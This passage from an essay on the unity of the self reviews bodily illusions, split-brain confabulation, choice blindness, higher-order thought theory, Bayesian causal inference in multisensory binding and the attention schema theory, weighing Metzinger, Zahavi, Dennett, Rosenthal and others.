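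In a second experiment, the stroking went on for up to half an hour. Participants then closed their eyes and slid their right index finger along a straight edge until it seemed to line up with their left one. They stopped too close to the rubber hand, and those who said the illusion had lasted longer made larger errors. The illusion was less common when the two brushes were out of sync.

All the participants knew the hand was rubber. This fits Metzinger's distinction between opaque thoughts, which a person can recognise as possibly wrong, and the bodily self-model, which knowledge does little to correct. But a hand is only a small part of a self, and nobody in these experiments felt that they were somewhere else.

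In 2007, two groups tried to shift where people felt their whole body to be. In one of the studies, *Video Ergo Sum*, Lenggenhager, Tadi, Metzinger and colleagues filmed people from two metres behind and showed them the film in a head-mounted display, so that they saw their own back in front of them. An experimenter stroked their back while they watched the strokes land on the figure, either at the same moment or after a delay. When the strokes matched, people tended to say that the figure felt like their own body. The experimenters then blindfolded them, moved them backwards and asked them to return to where they had been standing. They went too far forward, towards the figure, though only by a small part of the two metres. A mannequin's back produced a similar shift, but a plain block did not.

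Ehrsson (2007), in *The Experimental Induction of Out-of-Body Experiences*, also filmed people from behind, but touched each person's chest with a rod, out of their sight. At the same time, he moved a second rod towards a spot just below the cameras, where the chest of someone sitting at the cameras would be. Participants reported that they seemed to be sitting behind their real body and looking at it as if it were someone else's. When Ehrsson swung a hammer at the spot below the cameras, they sweated more if the two rods had earlier moved in time with each other.

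In one experiment people felt drawn forward into the body they saw, and in the other they felt drawn back to the place they saw from. So identifying with a body and having a viewpoint can apparently be separated, although in ordinary life they always go together. Both studies were small, and Lenggenhager and colleagues acknowledged that their participants did not have a full out-of-body experience, since they did not feel they had left their bodies.

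Some neurological patients do feel this. *Stimulating Illusory Own-Body Perceptions* (Blanke et al., 2002) describes a woman whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of her epilepsy. When they stimulated the right angular gyrus, a region towards the back of the brain, with a weak current, she felt that she was sinking into the bed. With a stronger current, she felt that she was floating near the ceiling and saw herself lying in bed below, though she could see only her legs and lower trunk.

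During out-of-body experiences, people usually feel that they have a second, ghostly body. In rare cases they feel no body at all and experience themselves only as a point from which they see. Metzinger still counts these as experiences of being embodied, because the point has a location and the person continues to think and direct attention from it. This stretches the word "embodied", but the cases do suggest that a person needs very little of the ordinary self-model to feel like someone.

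In *heautoscopy*, a person sees a double and can't tell which of the two bodies they are in, or seems to be in both. *Heautoscopy, Epilepsy, and Suicide* (Brugger and colleagues, 1994) describes a young man with epilepsy who got up one morning, turned around and saw himself still lying in bed. Angry that this person would not get up, he shouted at him and shook him. His awareness kept switching between the two bodies, until he no longer knew which one he was. He jumped out of a window to bring the two back together, and survived.

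A representation of one's own location can specify two places, just as a mistaken map can show one town twice. This could happen without any split in the man's experience. But his case shows that the sense of being one subject in one place can fail badly while there is still someone who is distressed about it. It is harder to say whether he ever experienced both positions at once, because remembering two experiences together doesn't show that they occurred together, as Schwitzgebel's driver illustrates.

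### How much of the illusion is suggestion

People in a rubber hand experiment can easily guess what they are supposed to feel. Lush and colleagues (2020), in *Trait Phenomenological Control Predicts Experience of Mirror Synaesthesia and the Rubber Hand Illusion*, proposed that such expectations may produce the illusion. Some people respond strongly to hypnotic suggestion. If told that their arm is too heavy to lift, they find that they can't lift it, and this doesn't feel deliberate. Lush and colleagues measured this trait in 353 people who also went through the rubber hand procedure, and those who responded more strongly to suggestion reported a stronger illusion. On this account, participants really have the experience, but they produce it themselves, without realising it, because the situation calls for it.

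The usual defence is that out-of-time stroking produces a weaker illusion in the same setting. Lush, Seth and Dienes (2021) replied in *Hypothesis Awareness Confounds Asynchronous Control Conditions in Indirect Measures of the Rubber Hand Illusion* that people expect this difference too. The comparison therefore can't separate the effects of the brushes from those of expectation, even when the illusion is measured by pointing error or sweating.

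Ehrsson and colleagues (2022), in *No Specific Relationship Between Hypnotic Suggestibility and the Rubber Hand Illusion*, pointed out that suggestible people also give higher ratings when the strokes are out of time. Suggestibility seems to raise ratings in general and does not account for the difference that timing makes. Slater and Ehrsson (2022), in *Multisensory Integration Dominates Hypnotisability and Expectations in the Rubber Hand Illusion*, reanalysed the data from the 353 participants. At every level of suggestibility, strokes that were in time produced a stronger illusion and a larger error in locating the hand than strokes that were out of time.

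This is good evidence that suggestibility isn't the whole explanation. It is weaker evidence against expectation, since people who respond little to hypnotic suggestion may still know which answer the experimenter hopes for. A better test would use delays too short for participants to tell which condition they are in. If the illusion still varied with timing, expectation could hardly be responsible.

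Metzinger's theory could survive either result. If expectation can make a rubber hand feel like one's own, the brain can produce a feeling of ownership without a real hand to match it, as he claims. The dispute matters more for his account of what anchors the self-model. He gives the main role to signals from the body, and a self-model that people can reshape by expecting it to change would be less firmly anchored than he supposes.

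### Whether a self survives the argument

The illusions show that the experience of having a body can be wrong about the body. They don't show that there are no selves, and the Danish philosopher Dan Zahavi thinks the rest of Metzinger's argument doesn't either. In his view, Metzinger has refuted the idea that the self is an unchanging inner substance, which few researchers now believe, and has overlooked a more modest kind of self that every experience involves.

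When Mary hears the song, her hearing is present to her in a way that the pedestrian's hearing of it is not. Zahavi calls this first-person givenness the minimal self. It is the way in which she has all of her experiences, not another object in them alongside the song and the wheel, or a quality like the taste of lemon. Suppose that someone sees a green apple and later remembers a yellow lemon. Both the object and the kind of experience have changed, but the two experiences still differ less radically from each other than either does from another person's experience. Zahavi concludes that something has stayed the same.

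The philosopher Galen Strawson also ties selves closely to experiences, but he holds that each experience has its own experiencer, so one human being has a vast number of short-lived selves. Zahavi replies that many changing experiences can share the same first-personal character, so the minimal self is not identical with any one of them. In *Consciousness, Self-consciousness, Selfhood*, his 2018 answer to critics, Zahavi concedes that some of his earlier formulations were ambiguous but maintains the link between consciousness and selfhood.

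Metzinger accepts a good deal of this. He says that a primitive, pre-reflective form of self-consciousness underlies all the others, but he doesn't think that describing it commits anyone to the existence of selves. In his reply to Gallagher, he argues that a scientific theory should assume only as much as it needs to explain the data. If a transparent self-model explains why experiences seem to be mine, there is no need to assume a self as well. He also accuses Zahavi of confusing what the laws of nature allow with what is merely logically possible.

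Metzinger also has an explanation for why his conclusion is so hard to believe. In the interview *Splendor and misery of self-models* (Metzinger, 2018), he says that intuitions take the form "I just know x" and give us no access to where the knowledge came from. We should therefore expect to feel certain that we are selves whether or not selves exist. This works well against anyone who relies on that feeling to defend an inner substance, but Zahavi relies instead on a description of what experience is like, and Metzinger largely agrees with that description.

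Much of the disagreement is therefore about the word "self". Metzinger says that we are processes, not things, and Zahavi can reply that a self might be a process. Metzinger gives no strong reason for reserving "self" for something that cannot change. *The Problem With Metzinger*, a critique of the book's metaphysics, objects that the theory relies heavily on the notion of a process, which needs defending like any other philosophical idea.

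There is also a factual disagreement about whether an experience can occur without seeming to be anyone's. Gallagher (2017) sides with Zahavi insofar as he defends a sense of ownership as part of a minimal sense of self. Metzinger thinks the sense of ownership can fail. He takes the alien thoughts that some people with schizophrenia report to be thoughts the brain has not integrated into the self-model. In his earlier work, Zahavi suggested instead that these patients may lack the sense of having *produced* the thought, since the patient who complains of an alien thought is the one who is aware of it.

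Even if first-person givenness is present in every experience, it doesn't explain why a person's experiences are unified. Mary's seeing and hearing are each given to her, but saying that both are given to the *same* subject already assumes part of what needs explaining. If somebody had two separate streams of consciousness, every experience in each could still be given in the first person.

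## The sense of being one person as an interpretation of one's own mind

For Metzinger, the impression of being one subject starts with the body and doesn't depend on thinking. Daniel Dennett, Rosenthal and the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga instead trace it to a process that interprets what is already going on in the brain as the activity of one person. Dennett describes this process as a kind of storytelling, Gazzaniga as a system in the left hemisphere that explains the person's behaviour, and Rosenthal as thoughts about one's own mental states.

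### No place where everything comes together

In his 1991 book *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett argued that there is no single place in the brain where what a person sees and hears becomes conscious together, though it is natural to suppose there is one. He called this imaginary place the Cartesian Theater. In his account, different parts of the brain settle different things, such as the colour of a coat or the words of a song, at slightly different times, and later processing can revise the results. What a person remembers and reports depends partly on when something, such as a question, prompts them. Dennett called this the *multiple drafts* model, comparing the process to an article that circulates among colleagues in several drafts without ever having a final version.

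One of Dennett's main arguments for this view uses an illusion. If a red spot flashes on a screen and a green spot flashes nearby a moment later, people see a single spot that moves across and turns green about halfway. But the brain could not register green until the second flash. Perhaps conscious experience lags behind the flashes, and the brain fills in the movement before the viewer sees anything. Or perhaps the viewer briefly sees two stationary spots, and a false memory of movement immediately replaces that experience. Either way, the viewer would sincerely report the same thing. Dennett concluded that there is no fact about which of these happened, because there is no exact moment at which something becomes conscious.

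I don't think the argument supports that conclusion. Two possibilities aren't necessarily the same just because nobody can tell them apart. On Rosenthal's theory, a state becomes conscious when its subject has a thought about it, so these two differ in whether that thought occurred before or after the brain filled in the movement.

Dennett's claim that the brain has no central place is easier to defend, but it doesn't count against phenomenal unity. Metzinger explains why the world appears as a whole by appealing to a large group of interacting neurons, an idea he takes from Edelman and Tononi, and that group has no centre either. The multiple drafts model does rule out one explanation of why Mary seems to be a single subject, namely that everything she experiences reaches her at one point in the brain, so Dennett needs a different one.

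### The self as a centre of gravity

*The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity* (Dennett, 1992) begins with a chair's centre of gravity, which helps explain why the chair will fall if you tip it far enough. The centre of gravity has a position but no other physical properties, and it isn't an atom or any other part of the chair. It can also move in ways that no physical object can. If you stick some gum on the handle of a water pitcher, the pitcher's centre of gravity shifts to a new position without passing through the points in between.

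Dennett thinks we make sense of what a human being does by treating their actions, beliefs and memories as those of a single character, and that we do the same with ourselves. He thinks the self is the imaginary point around which the resulting autobiography is organized.

It follows that looking for the self in the brain is a mistake. Suppose that, by chance, an engine's centre of gravity always moved exactly as one iron atom in its crankshaft did. The atom still wouldn't be the centre of gravity. Likewise, a group of brain cells whose activity matched everything a person said about themselves would not be that person's self.

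It also follows that some questions about a self have no answer. Dennett thinks that selves are somewhat like Sherlock Holmes, except that their stories are still in progress. Holmes has two nostrils, since readers can assume a normal nose even though Conan Doyle never mentions it, but there is no fact about whether he has a mole on his left shoulder blade. There is such a fact about Aristotle, even if no one can ever discover it. Dennett imagines readers asking John Updike about the youth of his character Rabbit Angstrom. Updike couldn't look up the answers, but he could write another novel that supplied them. People do something similar when they rethink their own pasts, though Dennett adds that they can't undo the parts that are already settled.

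Finally, Dennett holds that the number of selves need not match the number of bodies. If the best story about a human being makes more sense with two main characters than one, he is willing to say there are two selves. He applied this idea to multiple personality in this paper and in later work with the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey.

A self can be an interpretation without being unreal in the way that ghosts are. In *Artifactual selves*, a reply to the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker, Dennett (2016) describes the self as an abstraction like the Equator, a dollar or a poem, "made of no material but dependent on material vehicles", and explicitly denies that it is an illusion. His view is milder than Metzinger's. Metzinger thinks that our experience of ourselves depicts something that doesn't exist, whereas for Dennett, people who say they have a self are no more mistaken than sailors who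 say they have crossed the Equator. Dennett does use the word "illusion" about *unity*. He thinks that the brain's semi-independent systems cooperate well enough to produce some unity of behaviour, and that we then imagine more unity than there is.

Comparing the self to a centre of gravity doesn't fit very well with comparing it to a fictional character. A person can be wrong about where a chair's centre of gravity is, because that depends on how the chair's mass is distributed, but a character has whatever features the text gives it. If the self is more like a character, it is hard to see how people could be wrong about who they are, and yet they often seem to be. In *The Self as a Center of Psychological Gravity*, Sebo (2013) argues that Dennett doesn't make full use of his own analogy, and that we should treat the self as a centre of *psychological* gravity. If the self depends on a person's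 whole psychology, their story about themselves could be wrong. Infants and dogs, which don't tell stories, could also have selves.

### Whether a story needs a teller

The obvious objection is that stories have authors. Ishmael is fictional, but Herman Melville, who created him, was real. If selves are characters, it seems there must already be a real self to make them up.

Dennett answers with a thought experiment about a computer that writes novels and, he stipulates, isn't conscious and has no self. Its first novel begins "Call me Gilbert" and tells Gilbert's life story. Dennett then puts the computer on wheels and gives it a television eye. If you hit this robot with a baseball bat, Gilbert's story soon includes being hit by someone who looks like you. If the robot gets locked in a closet, it calls "Help me!", and after you let it out, it sends you a thank-you note signed "Gilbert".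 The hero's adventures match the robot's, yet no self wrote the story. Dennett thinks human brains are in the same position, since a brain doesn't understand what it is doing either.

When Dennett first presented these ideas in 1983, he expected some of his audience to find a novel-writing machine implausible. The example is easier to accept now that language models write passable stories on request, but Dennett only stipulates that the machine has no self.

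The example shows that a story about a self doesn't need a self to write it. But Gilbert's story is coherent because the same machine has the television picture, a record of earlier events and control of the printer. If half of its records never reached the program that writes the story, the story would leave them out. So a storyteller needs something like access unity before it can start, and the story can't be the original source of that unity.

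Dennett has a partial reply, which he adapts from the psychologist Julian Jaynes and admits is speculative. He suggests that our ancestors got into the habit of asking for help aloud. One day someone asked a question when nobody else was there, heard it, and found that the answer came to mind. By going out through the mouth and back in through the ears, the question had reached a part of the brain with no direct connection to the part that posed it. Over time people learned to do this silently, and it became verbal thought. On this account, talking to yourself can add to the access unity you started with. Nobody has tested the story, and it still requires some parts of the brain to be working together already for anyone to ask a question and understand it.

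The robot isn't conscious, so nothing seems any way to it, and the example can't explain why Mary has a *sense* of being one person. Dennett best explains something closer to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls narrative unity, in which a person's conscious states are integrated around goals that the person takes to be their own. Whether seeing a crowd and hearing a song go together at a given moment is a separate question.

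### The chicken claw and the snow shovel

Gazzaniga's account rests on experiments with split-brain patients. Surgeons had treated these patients' severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, which normally passes information between the brain's two hemispheres. When someone looks straight ahead, the left half of the scene reaches the right hemisphere, which also controls the left hand. The right half reaches the left hemisphere, which controls the right hand and, in most people, speech.

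In the 1970s, Gazzaniga and his graduate student Joseph LeDoux showed one patient two pictures at once, a snow scene to his right hemisphere and a chicken's claw to his left. The patient then had to choose matching pictures from a set of cards. According to Weber State University's *An Experiment with a Split-Brain Subject*, both hemispheres could see all the cards. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel, each a good match for the picture shown to the hemisphere controlling that hand.

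The experimenters then asked him why he had chosen these. Gazzaniga reports on a Planetary Society site that the patient said the claw went with the chicken, and that "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed." His reason for the claw was true, but he invented the reason for the shovel instead of saying that he didn't know. The snow scene had prompted his left hand to choose the shovel, and no information about that scene had reached his speech areas.

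Macmillan's *Our Divided Brain*, a psychology textbook chapter, gives another example. When experimenters send the instruction "Walk" to the right hemisphere alone, the patient gets up and starts walking. Asked why, the patient may reply, "I'm going into the house to get a Coke."

Gazzaniga called the system that produces these answers the *interpreter*. He told Big Think that many separate brain systems, possibly thousands, control behaviour, and that "this little narrator" in the left hemisphere turns the results into a story. He thinks this makes everyone, not just these patients, feel "coherent and unified".

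The experiment strongly supports the narrower conclusion that a person can give a false explanation of their own action, with no apparent sense of guessing, when the system that produces speech has no access to the real cause. This surprising result should worry people who rely on their own explanations of what they do.

The shovel case is much weaker evidence about where the sense of unity comes from. The patient never suggested that somebody else had pointed to the shovel. He seems to have assumed that one person had made both choices, and then looked for a reason why one person would make them both. His story about the shed fits that assumption but doesn't explain why he had it.

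Patients do not always find an explanation that accounts for all their behaviour. Koch's *What Split-Brain Patients Reveal About Consciousness* describes an interview in which the neurologist Victor Mark asked a woman how many seizures she had had since her operation. She held up two fingers of her right hand, and her left hand reached over and forced them down. Later she held up three fingers on one hand and one on the other. When Mark pointed this out, she said that her left hand often did things on its own. She was interpreting her own behaviour, but she did not attribute all of it to herself.

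In people whose corpus callosum is intact, information about the snow scene would ordinarily reach the speech areas, and they could give the real reason for choosing the shovel. According to Dennett, Gazzaniga argues that the operation either gave the patients a remarkable new talent for explaining themselves or revealed one that everybody has, and that the second is the better hypothesis to pursue. This seems right, but we can't infer from it how often the rest of us get our own reasons wrong, because an interpreter that usually has access to the real causes may usually report them correctly.

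It is also hard to check whether the interpreter produces the whole sense of unity. If it does, any experience in the disconnected right hemisphere should lack a sense of being one person. We can't ask, because the right hemisphere usually can't produce speech.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

Better evidence about ordinary people comes from research on *choice blindness*. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it, but on three of the fifteen pairs used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph.

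Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26 per cent even when counting those they said afterwards they had spotted. For the rest, they explained a choice they hadn't made. Some mentioned features, such as earrings, that belonged only to the face they had rejected.

The effect extends beyond strangers' faces to tastes, smells and moral opinions. In a 2010 study by the same group, supermarket shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, chose one, and were then asked to sample it again and explain their choice. When the researchers secretly gave them the other one instead, the shoppers noticed no more than a third of the time. In 2012, the researchers used a trick questionnaire that reversed people's answers to questions about morality. Sixty-nine per cent of participants missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued for the opposite of what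 they had just said they believed.

These people had intact brains, so surgery can't have caused their false explanations. But they were holding a photograph they had apparently just chosen, which is strong evidence that they chose it, and people don't expect researchers to do conjuring tricks. Some may also have noticed something odd and been too polite to mention it.

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?*, repeated the face experiment, but for some choices a trained interviewer first helped participants describe in detail how they had decided. Participants detected 80 per cent of the swaps in those choices. Evidently people can often recover information about their own choices, but usually don't try to and settle for a plausible reconstruction.

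This matters for a wider dispute about self-knowledge. *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (National Humanities Center, 2011) argues that people's mistakes about their own thoughts are so similar to their mistakes about other people's that both must come from the same fallible faculty for interpreting minds. Opponents accept that we sometimes interpret ourselves, but think that at other times we know our thoughts more directly. The interview result fits the opponents' view somewhat better, although a defender of interpretation could say that the interviews simply gave people more evidence to interpret.

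Choice blindness is further evidence that people can invent their accounts of themselves, but it does not show that their unity is invented. A participant who says they chose a woman's face for her earrings, when they had chosen a different face, is mistaken about both the choice and the reason. Even so, one person made the choice and is now explaining it.

### Thoughts about one's own states

Rosenthal's account of the sense of unity is the most precise of the three, and it follows from his theory of consciousness. He and the philosopher Josh Weisberg explain the motivation for this theory in *Higher-order theories of consciousness*. We don't call a feeling conscious if the person who has it is wholly unaware of it, so a mental state is conscious only if the person is in some suitable way conscious of it.

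For Rosenthal, the suitable way is to have a thought about the state. *From HOTs to Self-Representing States* (Raymont 2005) quotes the definition, which requires a "noninferential, nondispositional, assertoric thought" that one is in the state. One must actually have the thought, and it must be an affirmation that one is in the state, not a question about whether one is. It must also seem to come without inference. If Mary infers that she is angry only because a friend points out that she keeps slamming doors, that alone doesn't make her anger conscious. The thought is usually unconscious, because making it conscious would take a further thought about it.

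This gives Mary many separate thoughts about separate states, which doesn't look like a promising basis for a sense of unity. Rosenthal first suggests that one thought can cover many states at once. At a noisy party, you hear the conversations around you as a single din, yet you notice if someone across the room says your name, so you must have been hearing the separate conversations in some sense. On Rosenthal's view, a single thought made them conscious as an undifferentiated bunch. But he accepts that no single thought covers everything a person is conscious of, so he needs something else to link states that different thoughts make conscious.

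Suppose that Mary's seeing and her hearing are like this. Rosenthal's explanation then goes as follows:

1. Mary sees the protesters, and a thought with the content "I am seeing protesters" makes her seeing conscious.
2. She hears the song, and a separate thought, "I am hearing a song", makes her hearing conscious.
3. In each thought, "I" refers to whoever is having it. It doesn't describe that individual as, say, a driver or a woman called Mary. So nothing in the two thoughts marks their subjects as different.
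4. Mary tacitly assumes that both thoughts are about the same individual, as people generally do with their first-person thoughts.
5. If she attends to her own experience, the thoughts themselves become conscious, and it seems to her that a single self is both seeing and hearing.
6. The rest of the time, her sense of unity consists in expecting that she could attend to her states in this way whenever she liked.

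The fourth step matters most. Friesen points out that the word "I" isn't enough to link two statements or thoughts to the same person. If you overhear "I am tall" and later "I am the oldest in my family", you may have no idea whether the same person said both. And if you think "that could be a bear" about a shadow and "that looks like a hat" about a cloud, you don't conclude that you have seen a bear that looks like a hat. Both thoughts refer directly to their objects, and the rest of your mind treats the objects as different. People with dissociative identity disorder presumably think "I" as often as anyone else, without always taking it to refer to the same individual.

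Friesen thinks that Rosenthal can accept this point, and most minds have good reason to make the assumption. In one person's thoughts, "I" always refers to that person, whereas "this" and "that" refer to different things at different times. Since Rosenthal takes the self to be roughly the living creature, Mary's assumption is true. Her sense of being one subject comes from a mental process, but it isn't an illusion.

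A more serious problem concerns the sixth step. Friesen notes that many expectations have no noticeable effect on what experience is like. You expect that you could add two and three or wiggle your big toe if you wanted to, and this makes no difference to how you feel now. If the ordinary sense of unity is just another such expectation, it can't explain any feature of experience that is present all the time. Rosenthal could reply that there is no constant feeling of unity to explain, and that we find one only when we look for it. Schwitzgebel's absent-minded driver makes this reply more plausible.

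Friesen also objects that thoughts about one's own states require a concept of a mental state, which young children may not have. Until about three or four, they can't reliably say that someone who didn't see an object being moved will look for it in the old place. It is doubtful that most animals ever acquire the concept. This is a problem for Rosenthal if his account is meant to cover phenomenal unity, since an infant presumably experiences sights and sounds together. Some defenders of theories like his reply that the necessary thoughts can be much simpler, and the philosopher Peter Carruthers has accepted that young children and animals don't have conscious states at all. But the objection is not a problem for Rosenthal's theory as an account of the *sense* of unity, because infants may well have no impression of being one subject, even if their experience is unified.

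The account explains why Mary's seeing and hearing seem to have the same owner, but its main limitation is that it doesn't explain how they go together in experience. A single thought covering everything she is conscious of might explain this, but Friesen objects that such a thought would be enormously complicated, that introspection never reveals one, and that it is hard to see why animals would have evolved something that uses so many resources for so little benefit.

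Rosenthal has a better reply than setting the question aside. On his theory, what Mary's experience is like for her depends on how her thoughts represent her mental states, and there is no further layer of experience that could be disunified while seeming unified. So if her thoughts represent her seeing and hearing as occurring together, that may be all there is to their being together in her experience. Critics who think that representing unity isn't enough to create it must also reject his theory of consciousness.

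The two thoughts in the example, however, assign both states to Mary without representing them as occurring together. Bayne and Chalmers pointed out this gap in the case of the pain and the trumpet.

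## Unity as the brain's best guess about common causes

Rosenthal, Dennett and Gazzaniga all start with a person who already sees whole objects, but the brain has to assemble those too. It has to match colours to the right shapes, so that Mary sees a red banner and a green coat, not a green banner and a red coat. Neuroscientists call this the *binding problem*. On one influential view, the brain joins signals when they probably come from the same source. Some theorists extend this view to the self, which they take to be the source the brain infers behind a person's bodily and mental signals.

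### Colours on the wrong shapes

In 1982, the psychologists Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt showed that binding can fail in healthy people. They briefly flashed three coloured letters with black digits on either side. Viewers had to name the digits first and then report each letter with its colour and position, and they often gave one letter the colour of another. Psychologists call these errors *illusory conjunctions*. According to *Illusory conjunctions and the cerebral hemispheres*, people who see a quick flash of blue As and red Bs quite often report a blue B, but less often report a colour that was never on the screen, such as a green A. This suggests that they register the features correctly but lose track of which ones belong together.

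According to Treisman's *feature integration theory*, the errors occurred because naming the digits used up the attention that the letters needed. The theory holds that the visual system first registers colours and shapes separately, and that attention to a place then joins the features there. *Demystifying visual awareness* proposes instead that naming digits and letters together is too complex a decision to make all at once. It also points out that the researchers adjusted the display time until the task was neither too easy nor too hard, and that swapping features is one of the most obvious mistakes to make at that level of difficulty. If so, some viewers may have reported a blue B without seeing one.

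Evidence from brain damage is harder to explain in this way. A man known as R.M. had injuries towards the back of his brain on both sides, which left him with Balint's syndrome, a condition in which people can see only one object at a time. According to *The Neuropsychology of Feature Binding and Conscious Perception*, when researchers showed him a yellow square and a blue triangle, he might report a yellow triangle. He could not say where objects were, even while staring at them. He could still search fairly well for a target with one distinctive feature, but had great difficulty searching for a combination of two.

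*The Interaction of Spatial and Object Pathways* (1997) reports that R.M. mixed up the colours and shapes of two letters even when he looked straight at one of them and had up to ten seconds to answer. So brief displays and distracting digits can't fully explain such errors. His case fits Treisman's theory well, because a colour and a shape that belong to one object share a location, and he had lost track of locations. He is only one patient, but his case is good evidence that the brain has to combine features to produce a unified object, and that injury can stop it from doing so.

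The brain can also wrongly bind features that appear at different times. Zivony and Eimer (2024), in *Attention and feature binding in the temporal domain*, asked people to find a target in a rapid stream of characters and report its colour and identity. Participants often combined features of different characters. When they named the wrong character, they were also more likely to report that character's colour, which suggests that attention helps to bind the features that are present when it arrives.

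As Friesen noted, people who misplace colours in this way still seem to have one overall experience.

### One source or two

The brain still needs a way to determine which signals go together. In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that perception is an unconscious inference about the causes of our sensations. The claim is that perceptual processes give roughly the results that a good calculation of probabilities would, without anyone having to do any reasoning.

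Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, turned this idea into a model of how people combine sights and sounds. Suppose you see a flash and hear a beep at the same moment. Perhaps one object produced both, or perhaps two unrelated objects happened to go off together. Your brain has only a rough measurement of where each signal came from, and it is rougher for the beep. In the model, the probability of one source comes from Bayes' rule:

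P(one source, given the measurements) = p × L₁ ÷ [p × L₁ + (1 − p) × L₂]

Here p is the *prior*, the probability, before you take their positions into account, that a flash and a beep have one source. L₁ is the likelihood of these two measurements if there was one source, and L₂ is their likelihood if there were two.

Suppose the flash registers at 0 degrees, straight ahead, and the beep at d degrees to one side. The errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 degree for sight and 4 degrees for hearing. Sources are more likely to be near the centre than far out, with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, and p is one half.

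If there was one source, it could have been anywhere, so L₁ adds up the likelihood of both measurements over every possible position:

L₁ = e^(−101d²/3432) ÷ (2π√1716)

If there were two sources, the measurements are independent, so L₂ is the likelihood of one multiplied by the likelihood of the other:

L₂ = e^(−d²/232) ÷ (2π√11716)

The numbers come from the squares of the three standard deviations, which are 1, 16 and 100. Their pairwise products add up to 1716, and 3432 is twice that. Adding 100 to 1 and to 16 gives 101 and 116, whose product is 11716, and 232 is twice 116. Dividing L₁ by L₂ gives about 2.61 × e^(−0.0251d²). The prior odds are even, so this ratio is also the odds that there was one source.

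| Beep registers at | L₁ | L₂ | Probability of one source | Best estimate of the beep's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2° | 0.00342 | 0.00145 | 0.70 | 0.6° |
| 6° | 0.00133 | 0.00126 | 0.51 | 2.7° |
| 20° | 0.00000003 | 0.00026 | 0.0001 | 17.2° |

Two sources become more likely than one when the flash and the beep register a little over 6 degrees apart. Even if they registered at exactly the same place, the probability of a single source would be only 0.72, because hearing is so imprecise that two unrelated sources near the centre can easily seem to coincide. If the prior probability of a single source, p, were 0.28 instead of 0.5, the probability at 2 degrees would fall from 0.70 to 0.48.

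The last column shows how the beep's apparent position changes. Suppose the beep registers at 6 degrees. If you were certain that it shared a source with the flash, the best estimate would be 0.35 degrees, close to the flash, because sight is much more precise than hearing. If you were certain that there were two sources, the best estimate would ignore the flash and be 5.17 degrees, slightly closer to the centre than the measurement because sources tend to be central. The model averages these estimates according to how probable each case is, which gives 2.7 degrees. The beep seems to come from between the flash and its measured position. This is a mild version of the ventriloquist effect, in which the voice seems to come from the puppet's moving mouth.

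Körding and colleagues tested the model on nineteen students, who saw a flash, heard a tone, or both, at positions 5 degrees apart. The students pressed one button to report where the flash seemed to be and another for the tone. With four adjustable numbers, the model accounted for 97 per cent of the variance in the pooled answers, compared with 56 per cent for a model that always merges the two signals. The students' estimated prior probability of a common source averaged 0.28, so they were far from assuming that a flash and a tone must always go together.

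More impressively, the model also explains a second, stranger result. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, people pointed to a sound and also said whether it had the same cause as a light. When they said the causes were different, they tended to point too far away from the light. Körding and colleagues explain this as a selection effect. Hearing is imprecise, so people sometimes hear the sound as further from the light than it really is, and those are the trials on which they judge that there were two causes. The model accounted for 87 per cent of the variance in these errors, while earlier models predicted only errors towards the light.

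Later behavioural evidence supports this account. The review *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration* reports that people and other primates shift gradually from merging signals to separating them as the distance between the signals grows, with a range of partial merging in between. According to *Assessing the Role of the 'Unity Assumption' on Multisensory Integration*, a person's prior for a common source is stable over time within a given task, and people with a higher prior merge signals more. These results don't show that neurons carry out the calculation step by step. When Körding and colleagues published the model, they knew of a plausible neural mechanism only for the special case in which the signals certainly share one source.

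### The self as an inferred source

Just after Mary decides to tap the steering wheel, she sees a finger move, feels the joint bend and the wheel press back, and hears the tap. These signals agree because they all have one source, Mary. If they had separate sources, their agreement would be a remarkable coincidence.

The philosopher Jakob Hohwy and the neuroscientist Anil Seth both develop this idea within *predictive processing*, a framework in which the brain constantly predicts its own input and uses the errors to revise its model of what causes that input. In *The Predictive Mind* (2013), Hohwy treats binding as inference and, similarly, the self as something the brain infers to explain patterns in its own input. Seth gives the main role to signals from inside the body, such as those from the heart and gut. He thinks the brain predicts these signals to keep the body in a state it can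 survive in, and that emotions and the basic feeling of being a living body come from these predictions.

Metzinger describes a model of one self, and the inferential account adds that the model normally contains only one self because a single source best explains how the signals fit together. The account also suggests why a rubber hand can come to seem like part of the body, since strokes seen on it and felt on the real hand at the same time make a common source more probable. The inference is usually correct, because one organism really does produce the signals.

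The extension to the self has much weaker support than the model of flashes and beeps. Körding and colleagues could vary the distance between a light and a sound and measure the effect, but a thought and a heartbeat have no obvious equivalent of distance between them. The idea also has a gap. The song comes from the radio, not from Mary, yet her hearing of it is as much hers as her tapping is. A common source can explain why she takes the tap and the moving finger to be her own doing, but it can't explain in the same way why the song and the protesters appear to the same subject. To explain that, the account would have to appeal to something else about Mary that affects everything she perceives, such as the position of her head, since turning it shifts all the sights and sounds together.

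### The brain's sketch of its own attention

The American neuroscientist Michael Graziano thinks the important model is a model of attention. Signals in the brain compete with one another, and the few that win receive much deeper processing. Graziano argues that the brain can control this competition better with a model of it, just as it controls an arm better with a model of the arm. He calls the model of attention the *attention schema*.

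The attention schema is a simplified sketch of attention. It leaves out neurons and competing signals, since information about them would not help to control attention, and depicts attention as an immaterial hold that a person has on things. According to Graziano, this is what Mary is describing when she says she is aware of the song. He compares it to white light, a mixture of wavelengths that the visual system represents as pure and colourless.

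The causal-inference model and the attention schema theory both involve useful representations that leave out most of the detail. Körding and colleagues explain which signals the brain treats as belonging together, while Graziano explains why people are convinced that somebody inside is aware of the result. In his theory, the brain represents the song, Mary, and a relation of awareness between them, and it does the same for the protesters. The same Mary appears in both representations, which gives her an impression of being one subject, much as Rosenthal's "I" does. Graziano's version has the advantage that an animal could have it without any concept of a mental state.

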